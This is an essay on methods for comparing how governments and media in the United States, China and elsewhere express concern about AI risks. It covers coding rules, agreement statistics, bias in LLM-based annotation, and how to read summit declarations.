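The Chinese result has a broader basis, since "stability" occurs at least nine times. But it appears in only 128 of the 2,294 windows that contain *anquan*, or under 6 per cent, and only slightly more often than "evaluation". Guo and Zhang greatly overstate this result when they call *anquan* "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order". The European result is the best supported, because "health" appears in 715 of the 1,626 windows that contain "safety". But the AI Act is partly a product-safety law, in which "health" and "safety" routinely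 appear together. An American product-safety law might produce the same pattern.

A window also appears to cover more text in English than in Chinese. The terms listed in the paper's appendix account for about 96 per cent of the American tokens implied by the window counts, but only about a third of the Chinese ones. Ordinary English prose uses far more words than the few dozen policy terms listed, so the program seems to have discarded most other words before it counted windows. A window of fifteen remaining English terms could therefore span several sentences, although Guo and Zhang chose the window to approximate a single clause. The program seems to have kept a much wider vocabulary in Chinese, so a Chinese window probably covers less text.

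Guo and Zhang do not publish a full list of documents or results for other window sizes. Both would help to show how much the choice of documents and window size matters. Chinese uses the same word for "safety" and "security", so one cannot appear as the other's neighbour, whereas "security" is the second-closest neighbour of "safety" in the EU texts. Merging the two words in English would also make the comparison fairer.

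They are right to warn that governments can agree on the word "safety" and have different dangers in mind. But a count of neighbouring words doesn't show that governments are unable to discuss a particular danger, such as a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. To find that out, a person or a program has to read whole passages and see what they say about that danger.

### A codebook with four questions

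For comparisons of concern about AI, the codebook, or set of written coding rules, should ask four separate questions about each risk.

- **Mention:** does the text refer to the risk at all?
- **Endorsement:** does the author accept that the risk is real, reject it, or report someone else's view without taking a position?
- **Salience:** how much weight does the author give the risk relative to other concerns?
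- **Proposed action:** what, if anything, does the author want someone to do about it?

The think-tank report that gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority shows why a single code for "concerned" is not enough. According to Concordia AI, the report's publisher, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), ranked risks by potential harm, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked above loss of control because they were much more likely, although less severe. CAICT still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

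A study that codes only mentions of a risk would count CAICT as worried, while a study of its stated priorities might count it as unconcerned. With four codes, a researcher can report that CAICT accepts that the risk exists, ranks it fairly low for now and recommends preparing for it. The table applies the codes to loss of control and related long-term risks in four Chinese texts.

| Text | Endorsement | Salience | Proposed action |
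|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT report, 2025 | Accepts | Medium to low, on its own scale | Monitoring and technical preparation |
| TC260's Framework 2.0, 2025 | Accepts | Unclear, one of nearly 30 risks | Final decisions by humans, with emergency "circuit breakers" |
| Essay by the legal scholar Zhou Hui | Accepts | Low, as it isn't the essay's main subject | Power for the State Council to suspend dangerous AI work |
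| TC260's technical guidance on generative AI, February 2024 | Accepts as possible | Low, with no specific tests | Companies should consider the risks |

Zhou gives the risk little space but proposes the most drastic action in the table, so low salience doesn't always mean mild action. Framework 2.0 is hard to code for salience because it lists many risks and, as Sheehan and Singer note, leaves open how the Party would rank them. An appendix puts human control first in a list of principles, but the order may not be a ranking. The coder should record salience as "unclear" rather than guess.

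Coders also need a rule for when a quotation counts as endorsement. Another CAICT report prominently cited Geoffrey Hinton's fears that AI might take over, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. The citation shows that CAICT considered his view worth reporting, but it would count as endorsement only if the report went on to agree with him or relied on his warning in its own argument. Without such a rule, coders will differ on whether respectful quotations count as agreement.

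Coders should classify a passage by the danger it describes, even when its wording suggests another category. For example, Framework 2.0's warning that extremists might use AI to learn about weapons of mass destruction includes the phrase "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". The warning belongs under misuse because the danger comes from people, but a keyword search would file it under loss of control. Headings can also hide a relevant passage. A CAICT safety test described by Siddiqui and colleagues lists hazardous chemicals under "content security", beside gambling and pornography. A coder who went by the heading would miss a possible sign of concern about chemical weapons.

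Some texts propose action without specifying the danger it would address. *AI Safety in China* #20 describes a high-level official text that calls for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, and refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. A coder can confidently record the proposed systems, but shouldn't code the text as mentioning loss of control just because emergency response would be useful against it.

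A coder judging salience sometimes has to look beyond the document to the event around it. In November 2025 an expert report for the World Internet Conference, a large Chinese forum organised by the country's internet regulator, warned of threats to "even human survival". Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, so the conference's political hosts apparently gave extreme risks less weight than the experts did.

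Coders can disagree about partial cases even when a definition is careful. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) describes two coders who decided whether groups of political texts took a stance on a policy. Almost all their disagreements arose because one coder recorded a stance only if every text in the group concerned the policy, while the other accepted a group in which only some did. Coders of AI statements will face similar cases, such as a speech that discusses loss of control in one paragraph and weapons in the next. The codebook should include an example of each common borderline case, with instructions for coding it.

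### How Siddiqui and colleagues coded their passages

Siddiqui and colleagues coded the US and Chinese documents with categories from AGORA, the online collection of AI policy documents. AGORA's categories were meant for whole documents, but Siddiqui and colleagues applied them to individual passages. Coding passages is more precise because a long executive order can discuss both discrimination and biological weapons, and a single label for the whole order would not show what it says about either. They also revised some definitions and added two categories, one for dangerous capabilities and one for using AI to improve safety.

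Researchers fluent in the relevant languages read and tagged each document line by line. A passage could receive several tags. For example, a requirement to test models for help with weapons would count as both a risk and a way of governing it. The researchers flagged difficult cases for the team, and an editor checked samples from the whole collection. Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion.

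| Overlap | Criterion | Risks with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Most or all of the material shows that the two countries understand the topic in the same way | Limited transparency for users, poor reliability |
| Moderate | Some shared understanding, but with important differences | Lack of robustness, bias, lack of interpretability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Most of the evidence shows different understandings or emphases | Privacy |

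The grades compare how the countries understand a topic, so they don't measure how worried either one is. Two countries that each mention a risk once, in similar terms, could receive a "strong". The boundaries between grades are also imprecise. If 60 per cent of the passages on a topic agree, one reader might call the overlap strong and another moderate.

The category of dangerous capabilities is too broad for one grade, since it includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion, and AI that acts or copies itself without human control. Siddiqui and colleagues describe "quite strong overlap" on weapons, but found little recognition in China of persuasion as a danger, and much more discussion of autonomous AI in the United States than in China. The overall grade of "moderate" does not show these differences, so anyone preparing a dialogue on biological weapons would do better to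 read the passages on weapons than to rely on the grade.

Siddiqui and colleagues chose not to calculate a reliability statistic, explaining that qualitative coding is interpretive and that they relied on expertise and group review. Discussion helps correct mistakes and reveal vague definitions, but readers still can't tell how often the two graders disagreed beforehand or whether one of them usually gave way. Since the graders worked independently at first, the team could have reported their initial agreement with almost no extra work.

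### Measuring agreement between coders

The percentage of cases on which two coders agree is easy to calculate but can be misleading, because coders who rarely use a category will agree on most cases by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose two coders read 100 statements and decide whether each one endorses the view that losing control over AI is a risk. Both say yes to 10 statements and no to 80, and they disagree about the other 10. They agree on 90 per cent of the statements, so the observed disagreement is 0.10.

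To find the disagreement expected by chance, the researcher pools all 200 decisions. There are 30 yeses, made up of two for each of the 10 agreed statements and one for each of the 10 disputed ones. The other 170 decisions are noes. Two decisions drawn at random from this pool would differ with a probability of

(2 × 30 × 170) / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.256.

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.256, or about 0.61. Krippendorff recommended at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and treated 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value for tentative ones. The coders fall short of both thresholds despite agreeing on nine statements out of ten. They agreed on only half of the 20 statements to which at least one of them said yes, and those statements matter most for the study.

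The same rate of agreement would give a much higher alpha if the statements were more evenly divided between yes and no. If both coders said yes to 45 statements and no to 45, and disagreed about 10, alpha would be about 0.80. Warnings about extreme risks are usually rare, so studies of them need especially clear coding rules to reach an acceptable alpha.

Alpha also doesn't show whether one coder says yes more often than the other, which matters when comparing countries. In the first example, each coder might have said yes to five of the disputed statements, so that both report a share of 15 per cent, or one might have said yes to all ten, so that one reports 20 per cent and the other 10. Alpha is 0.61 in both cases. If the stricter coder then handled all the Chinese texts and the more lenient one all the American texts, Americans would appear twice as worried even if the true shares were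 equal.

Ideally, bilingual coders should work on both countries' texts in random order. Where that's impractical, each country's team should code the same set of translated passages so that the researcher can see which team is stricter. The study should report alpha separately for each country and each question, because coders may agree almost perfectly about mentions and hardly at all about salience, and an average would hide the difference.

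### Coding by language model

People can code a few hundred passages by hand, but tens of thousands of speeches would take years. Researchers increasingly give the codebook to a large language model instead. Some results in Chinese are encouraging. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, asked four models to identify the parts of stories told aloud in Mandarin. The best model's agreement with human coders was 0.794 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha, compared with 0.872 between the humans. The model reduced the time required by 65 per cent. In *Ground Truth Generation for Multilingual Historical NLP using LLMs* (2025), a model labelling words in historical Chinese texts made 31 errors in 1,807 tokens.

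Labelling a noun is much easier than deciding whether a minister endorses a warning or merely repeats it. Zhao and colleagues found that models had persistent trouble with categories that depended on subtle differences in meaning. Endorsement and salience are both categories of this kind.

A model may also apply the same rules differently in different languages. *Universal NER v2* (2026) compared models with human coders at finding the names of people, places and organisations in 19 datasets. Agreement ranged from strong in one Greek dataset to low in one Czech dataset. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), models and humans marked errors in translated texts. In translations from English into Chinese, the models marked 420 errors on average and the humans 171. In translations into Icelandic, the models marked fewer than the humans, 563 against 752. The human counts aren't necessarily right,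 but a researcher comparing languages would reach different conclusions from the models' counts than from the humans'.

Translating statements into English before coding them can help. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026), a study of news comments in Luxembourgish, GPT-5 performed best on English translations. But translating *anquan* in Chinese AI texts means choosing between "safety" and "security" before the model codes the passage. Testing the model on both the originals and the translations would be sensible, as would keeping the notes on *anquan* with each passage.

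#### Errors that change the result

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which consistently lean in one direction. Random errors tend to make real differences harder to see. Systematic errors can make a difference appear where none exists, for example when a model regularly misses polite or indirect warnings and one country's officials write that way more often.

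The direction of the error can also depend on the model. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), some models label harmful content too leniently, and others label political statements neutral too often. Changing models halfway through a project could alone reverse the conclusion. For example, if one model coded the American texts and a cheaper one coded the Chinese texts, the researcher could mistake a difference between models for a difference between countries.

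A model's labels also depend on its instructions and the surrounding text. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that ambiguous definitions shifted a model's labels by 12 to 13 points, and signs of prestige shifted them by about as much. Changes in context shifted them by 69 to 85 points. A model might therefore rate the same warning differently depending on whether the speaker was a famous professor or an unknown one. Removing speakers' names before coding mention and endorsement would reduce that risk.

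Researchers who can reword the instructions can also get the answer they want, perhaps without realising it. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites a replication of 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, in which a few paraphrased prompts were enough to make any of the results statistically significant. Researchers should therefore settle on the prompt and the exact model version before they see the national totals, and publish both.

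Many of these tests used older models. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but a lower overall error rate doesn't guarantee equal error rates in English and Chinese.

#### Correcting the national shares

To see how unequal errors distort a comparison, suppose that 20 per cent of statements in each of two countries truly express concern about extreme risks. A model codes 1,000 statements from each country, in English for one and Chinese for the other. Its sensitivity is how often it correctly labels statements that express this concern, and its specificity is how often it correctly labels those that do not.

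| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Concerned statements labelled as concerned | 180 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Other statements labelled as concerned | 80 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Observed share | 26% | 18% |

The study would report that concern is almost one and a half times as common in the English texts, although the true shares are identical. Checking the model's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the model labels 90 per cent of the statements correctly in both languages but makes different kinds of mistakes in each.

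If the researcher knows the sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests recovers the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For English this gives (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.80, or 20 per cent. For Chinese it gives (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65, also 20 per cent.

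The researcher needs separate error rates for each language. Suppose the researcher tests the model only in English and applies those error rates to both countries. The corrected Chinese share becomes 0.08 / 0.80, or 10 per cent, which makes concern seem twice as common in the English texts. This comparison is worse than the uncorrected one.

The team has to estimate the error rates from statements that people have coded by hand. These should be a random sample of the texts in the study, because a model that performs well on news articles may do badly on ministry documents. The sample also has to be fairly large. Among 200 randomly chosen Chinese statements, only about 40 would express concern, so an estimated sensitivity of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Even if the specificity were known exactly, the corrected share could be anywhere from about 16 to 25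 per cent. The team can narrow this range with little extra work by hand-coding more of the statements that the model labelled as concerned, as long as it weights them back to their real proportion.

*Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) describes a more flexible correction called design-based supervised learning, which also requires a hand-coded sample. It is useful when the researcher wants to relate concern to another variable, such as the speaker's profession, and not just estimate a share. Error rates may also vary within a language. A model could recognise blunt warnings from scientists but miss the same worry in officials' formal language, so the sample should contain enough statements from both groups to check them separately.

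Every such correction assumes that the human codes are correct. If the human coders reach an alpha of only 0.61, much of the model's apparent error may come from disagreement among them. The team should then clarify the codebook and repeat the hand-coding before estimating the model's error rates.

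## Comparing the results across countries and over time

National totals can be accurate but not comparable. After ranking the speakers and correcting the coding errors, researchers still have to check that the texts from each country match in genre, occasion, audience, volume and date. Regulations list harms that officials can act on, while people are freer to speculate in interviews. A minister may talk about growth at a trade fair and about catastrophe at a safety summit a week later. A country that publishes twice as much about AI will produce more warnings, even if people there are no more worried.

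Differences in genre can distort comparisons between countries. In the sample that Siddiqui and colleagues collected, company documents supplied 48 per cent of the Chinese quotations but only 12 per cent of the American ones. Suppose that in both countries 40 per cent of company quotations and 10 per cent of all other quotations concerned dangerous capabilities. The overall share would be 24 per cent for China and 14 per cent for the United States. China would seem almost twice as concerned, but only because more of its quotations came from companies.

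A researcher can avoid this by reporting each genre separately or by giving the genres equal weight in both countries. In the example, counting company and other quotations equally gives 25 per cent for each country. But this works only if each genre contains similar kinds of documents in both countries. The American company documents accompanied new models, while the Chinese ones also included white papers on governance, which have more room for general worries.

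The number of quotations also depends on document length. American executive documents supplied about 18 quotations each and Chinese state documents about five. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to length and relevance. The share of documents that mention a risk, or the number of mentions per thousand words, would be a fairer measure.

### Many quotations from few documents

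Ten quotations from one document are weaker evidence than one quotation from each of ten documents. The same drafters wrote all ten under the same instructions, so once a reader has seen a few, the rest add little. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the average number of quotations per document, and ρ is the correlation between quotations from the same document. If ρ is 0, quotations from the same document are no more alike than quotations from different documents, and if ρ is 1, all the quotations from a document make the same point. Dividing the number of quotations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. The table assumes that ρ is 0.2.

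| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 241 | 189 |
| Documents | 30 | 14 |
| Quotations per document (m) | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| Design effect | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Effective observations | 100 | 54 |

The correction can change a conclusion. Suppose about half of the quotations in each country concern misuse, and the two shares differ by 15 percentage points. If all 430 quotations were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points, and the difference would look real. With 100 and 54 effective observations, the margin is about 17 points, so chance could explain the difference.

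The value of 0.2 is an assumption. At 0.05 the effective numbers would be 178 and 116, and at 0.5 they would be 53 and 26. The formula also overstates the effective number when one document is much longer than the others, as President Biden's executive order was. If the order had supplied 100 of the American quotations, the effective number for the United States would fall from 54 to about 16.

Siddiqui and colleagues did not test for statistical significance, so the problem arises only if someone reuses their counts to rank the countries. The simplest safeguard is to resample whole documents instead of single quotations and see how much the result changes. This resampling still treats the documents as a random sample, which they were not.

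### News coverage in six countries and in 27

News articles are more numerous than policy documents and more alike in genre. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared coverage in six countries. They used GDELT, an online news database, to find English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. Removing press releases and news aggregators left 178,172 links, but because of missing pages and paywalls, they could retrieve the text of only 31,252 articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, found negative effects of AI in 12,385 of these and sorted the effects into seven categories of risk. The table shows the share of each country's articles that covered each of three categories.

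| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | AI system safety and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 18.9% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 21.4% |
| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 18.4% |

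The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security. But the test treats each article as independent, and articles from one newspaper share editors and readers. Three outlets supplied all the South African articles, and one of them, the *Daily Maverick*, supplied 148 of the 206, so the South African result may reflect that outlet more than the country. Even if the correlation between articles from the same outlet were only 0.05, the 206 articles would carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. The margin of error on South Africa's 44.7 per cent would then be roughly 18 points either way, a range that easily includes the American figure.

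The choice of outlets affects the results in large samples too. Within the United States, 36.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxic content, against 24.9 per cent from left-leaning ones. This 11-point gap is slightly wider than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six countries. The two groups also meant different things by discrimination. Right-leaning outlets complained of AI systems biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones reported, for example, that mortgage algorithms disadvantaged applicants of colour.

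Outlets can also be assigned to the wrong country. The American sample includes 123 articles from CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, and 26 from *The Economist*, which is based in London. These 149 articles are under 2 per cent of the American sample, too few to matter much, but the same number of misplaced articles would have greatly changed the South African results.

The same team's *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers 27 countries, using the same database, language and period, so it extends the six-country study but can't independently confirm it. GPT-4o found negative effects in 16,312 of 42,853 articles. Of these, 50.6 per cent covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, 32.9 per cent covered legal risks and threats to rights, and 7.2 per cent covered existential risks, which included loss of control and human extinction. The articles on existential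 risks made up under 3 per cent of all those collected.

Existential risks appeared in 9 per cent of articles with negative effects in both Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 per cent in North America, while Africa had the lowest share. These comparisons are uncertain, partly because the instructions in the paper's appendix define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, which is apparently a copy of another category's definition. This may be only a printing mistake, since the model found 95 per cent of the existential risks that human coders had identified. It also labelled some other risks as existential, so the figure of 7.2 per cent is probably a little high.

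Countries are represented very unevenly within the regions. India supplied almost half of the Asian articles and China about 5 per cent, so the "Asian" figure reflects Indian newspapers far more than Chinese ones. China's 549 articles came from outlets that publish in English, which makes them a poor guide to what most Chinese people read. The sample has no articles from Latin America.

Both studies are useful evidence of which dangers readers of free English-language news were likely to encounter. That press gave ordinary social and legal problems far more attention than human extinction. Prominence in the news doesn't establish a national position, though. An Indian newspaper that reports a Canadian scientist's warning adds to India's total, because the categories record the danger and not who raised it. Editors also choose stories for reasons that have little to do with government policy.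 Sorting the articles by the nationality and office of the people quoted would bring the results closer to a comparison of national views.

### Speeches on a common occasion

Another approach is to compare what countries say on the same occasion. Each September, leaders or ministers from nearly every UN member state speak in the General Assembly's general debate, with a suggested limit of 15 minutes each. Comparing these speeches holds genre, audience and date roughly constant and limits differences in length. It also includes small states that most AI studies ignore. If one president spends three minutes on AI and another spends none, that is some evidence that their priorities differ, although a country at war has less time for any other subject.

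Security Council meetings on AI allow a more detailed comparison, because every speaker has to address the subject. But the Council has only 15 members, ten of which serve two-year terms, so a comparison of two meetings several years apart should include only the countries that spoke at both. In both bodies, governments are speaking to foreigners, and they may tell their own citizens something else.

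Mentions in parliament reflect domestic debate more closely, but parliaments differ greatly in how much they say. Suppose one parliament mentions loss of control over AI 500 times in 50 million words, and another mentions it 40 times in two million. The first has more mentions, but the second has twice the rate, at 20 per million words against ten. Even a rate is hard to interpret for China, whose full legislature meets for one short session a year and rarely airs disagreements in public. A low count there could reflect how the institution works rather than how worried its members are.

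### Who signed the summit declarations

The record of the four international AI summits from 2023 to 2026 shows why signatures are hard to use as a measure of concern, although summit statements seem to offer an even better match across countries because every signatory endorses the same words.

| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
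| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 61 countries, by one count | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Signatures are an unreliable measure of a government's concern. China's was missing in May 2024 and back nine months later, but other evidence from that May suggests that its concern had not disappeared. Chinese and American officials held talks on AI in Geneva, and Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, joined a set of company pledges at the Seoul summit, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. A signature may be missing because the government objected to the text, the host or the format, or because it did not attend.

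India is missing from the Seoul Declaration (2024), which the leaders of a small group of countries adopted on the first day of the Seoul summit. It appears in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which a larger group of ministers issued the next day. A researcher who checked only the leaders' text might wrongly conclude that India had refused to take part.

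The texts also cover different subjects. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) came from a meeting on the most capable AI systems and acknowledged that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm. The Paris statement called for inclusive and sustainable AI, and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reports that the summit sidelined discussion of AI's risks. The New Delhi text mentions security but calls it "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). A country that signed all three accepted one statement about extreme risks and two mainly about other subjects.

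For the same reason, the American and British refusals to sign in Paris are weak evidence of either government's view of extreme risk. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against "excessive regulation", as DW (2025) reported, but Reuters noted that Washington did not immediately explain why it had not signed. A British spokesperson said only that the United Kingdom would sign up to initiatives in its national interest. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* lists France, India, Japan, Australia and Canada among the countries that signed alongside China. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit 15 months earlier, so its refusal is unlikely to mean that it now cared less about AI safety than all of them.

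#### Why a signature is weak evidence

Diplomats negotiate a declaration until enough governments can accept it, so the text may not match what any of them would have written alone. On a scale from 0 to 10 for the strength of a warning, one government might want a 3 and another a 9. If each will accept anything within three points of its preference, both can sign a text rated 6. Their signatures show that each could accept the text, but not how much their preferences differed.

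Officials may also settle the wording before the leaders arrive. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the Council of the European Union sent delegations the text of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), "to be adopted" there. Reading the statement as a record of what leaders concluded in Paris would therefore get the order of events wrong. By contrast, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the discussions, but in the name of the United Kingdom alone, so it is better evidence of Britain's reading of the meeting than of anyone else's views.

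A signature is least informative when nearly every government signs. Suppose that a government worried about AI would sign a mild declaration 95 per cent of the time, and an unworried one 90 per cent of the time. A reader who thought a government was 50 per cent likely to be worried should raise that estimate only to about 51 per cent if it signs. If it refuses, and the reader knows that the refusal had to do with the risks, the estimate should fall to 33 per cent.

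Even the number of signatories depends on when they were counted and what was counted. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described all 88 as countries, although it listed an international agricultural fund among them. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91, which suggests that others joined later.

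Each government's speeches at the summit would be better evidence of its own view, and so would the amendments it proposed, if they became public. At the UN, governments can explain their position when the General Assembly adopts a resolution, and co-sponsoring a resolution shows more support than letting it pass. China co-sponsored the American-led resolution on AI in 2024. That resolution dealt largely with sustainable development and unequal access to technology, so China's support is mainly evidence of interest in those subjects.

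### Ideas that cross borders

People in one country read what people in another write, so countries are not fully separate cases, though comparisons usually treat them that way. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In 1888 Francis Galton heard Edward Tylor present a statistical comparison of marriage customs among several hundred peoples. Galton asked how many of them had copied or inherited their customs from a common source, because peoples who shared a source did not count as separate evidence.

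AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) documents this kind of borrowing. Its author examined 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays on superintelligence, including "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. AI Era, a popular technology account on WeChat, summarised Amodei's essay the day after he published it. Coverage of each of these two essays probably reached more than a million readers.

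Some Chinese posts that warn of the same path to catastrophe as American essays are summaries of those essays. They are good evidence that the ideas have reached China, but weak evidence that anyone there worked them out independently or agrees with them. About 85 per cent of the 61 sources took no position on the essay they discussed. The author calls the coverage "sympathetic", which may describe its tone fairly, but under a codebook that separates mention from endorsement, most of it would count only as mention.

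Texts can also change when they are republished or discussed in another country. All four essays dealt with competition between the United States and China, but only 43 per cent of the Chinese sources mentioned it. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". AI Frontiers attributes most of these changes to individual editors, not state instructions. The changes make the two countries' discussions look more alike, because the Chinese versions keep the discussion of shared dangers but omit much of what the essays say about the rivalry.

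A borrowed concern can still be sincere. A Chinese engineer who first read about loss of control in an American essay may worry as much as the essay's author, and belongs in any count of worried people. Galton's objection applies when someone uses the countries to test an explanation. For example, a researcher might argue that building advanced AI makes a country's experts fear it, and cite the United States and China as evidence. China is a much weaker example if its experts learned the fear from American experts.

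Researchers can reduce the problem by recording where each argument came from. When counting independent judgements, they can treat an original and its summaries and translations as one. Anything Chinese writers add, such as a new argument, a local example or a proposal for Chinese regulators, is more informative. Researchers can also compare dates. A burst of posts in the week after a famous essay probably reflects the essay, while a steady flow of articles before it would suggest that the concern already existed.

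### Keeping results dated

On 20 January 2025, nine months after Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents, President Trump rescinded the Biden executive order that had supplied much of their American evidence. Some of their findings depended heavily on the order. For example, it was one of only two American documents in their set that discussed the general cybersecurity of AI systems, along with a notice from the federal cybersecurity agency.

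They argue that much of American policy survived the change of administration, including export controls on advanced chips, work on international standards and a limited willingness to talk to China. They say the largest shift was in framing, since the new administration avoided the word "safety". That is a fair point about policy, but it creates a problem for studies of language, because a researcher who counted "safety" in American executive documents before and after January 2025 could find a steep fall even in areas where policy had hardly changed.

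A rescinded text should stay in the corpus because it is still good evidence of what a past government said, but it should be labelled so that readers do not mistake it for current policy. Each entry should therefore give the date of the text, the date it was collected and, if it has lost its force, the date that happened. The researcher can then report a result such as "Of 189 passages from 14 American documents collected in April 2024, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025." The researcher should also repeat the analysis without the rescinded text and use the past tense for any finding that disappears.

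The articles sampled in the news studies end in October 2024, before Trump returned to office and 21 months before Xi's speech on loss of control. The studies can serve as a baseline for measuring later change, but they don't describe coverage in late 2026.

### Testing for change

Even when a study uses the same sampling frame and coding rules at both dates, an apparent rise in concern may be due to chance. Suppose that the share of speeches on AI that mentioned loss of control rose from 10 per cent (20 of 200) in 2024 to 18 per cent (45 of 250) in 2026. If every speech were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase would run from about 2 to 14 points. If each speaker gave five speeches a year, with a correlation of 0.2 between speeches by the same speaker, the interval would run from slightly below zero to about 16 points. There would still be evidence of an increase,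 but it would be much weaker.

Following the same people gives a sharper test. Suppose 50 officials spoke about AI in both years, and 12 began to mention loss of control while three stopped. If officials were equally likely to start or stop, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time. The other 35 don't affect the test, because they mentioned loss of control either in both years or in neither.

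Change within one country can be easier to measure than the difference between two countries. If a search favours worried speakers by the same factor at both dates, the bias cancels when the researcher divides the later odds of concern by the earlier odds. When the observed odds double, the true odds have doubled too, even if both observed figures are badly inflated. The researcher can do this for each country and compare the two changes without knowing how biased either search was.

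The bias doesn't cancel out if it changes between the dates being compared. A database may reopen to foreign readers, or a leader's speech may make a once-sensitive phrase safe to use, or even expected. Chinese officials had a new reason to mention loss of control after July 2026, so a rise in mentions after that date would partly reflect how quickly they adopted Xi's language. Researchers should choose which dates to compare before looking at the counts, because almost any uneven series rises between some pair of months.

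When a government changes, official warnings can fall without anyone changing their mind. Most of the people who spoke for the American executive branch in 2024 had left by the end of January 2025. Separating officials who spoke in both periods from those who arrived or left shows how much of the fall came from changes in personnel. Many members of Congress served throughout, so the same comparison could show whether individuals there had become more or less worried.

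## Why public statements depart from private views, and what private records show

A researcher can choose, translate, code and compare statements correctly and still be wrong about what the speakers think, because people have reasons to hide or exaggerate their views on AI. Outsiders occasionally get to read what the same people or organisations wrote in private, and a few researchers have used such records to check public statements.

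### What pushes stated concern up or down

Censors are more likely to remove accounts of actual failures than general expressions of concern, so the surviving texts may make officials and scientists sound worried without showing what has gone wrong.

Self-censorship probably affects more texts than censorship does, because authors who expect trouble drop a passage before any censor sees it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* observes that Chinese intellectuals have considerable freedom to comment on their own fields until the leadership settles on a view. They probably became less free to comment on loss of control over AI in July 2026, when Xi called for measures to guard against it. Experts who think the danger is imaginary now have a reason to keep quiet, whereas earlier the more worried experts may have been the ones holding back.

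Employers can silence people too. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. Such agreements hide the concerns of the people who know most about an American company's problems.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argued that preference falsification reinforces itself, since each person who hides an opinion makes it look rarer and gives others more reason to hide it. It can also end abruptly, as it did in Eastern Europe in 1989.

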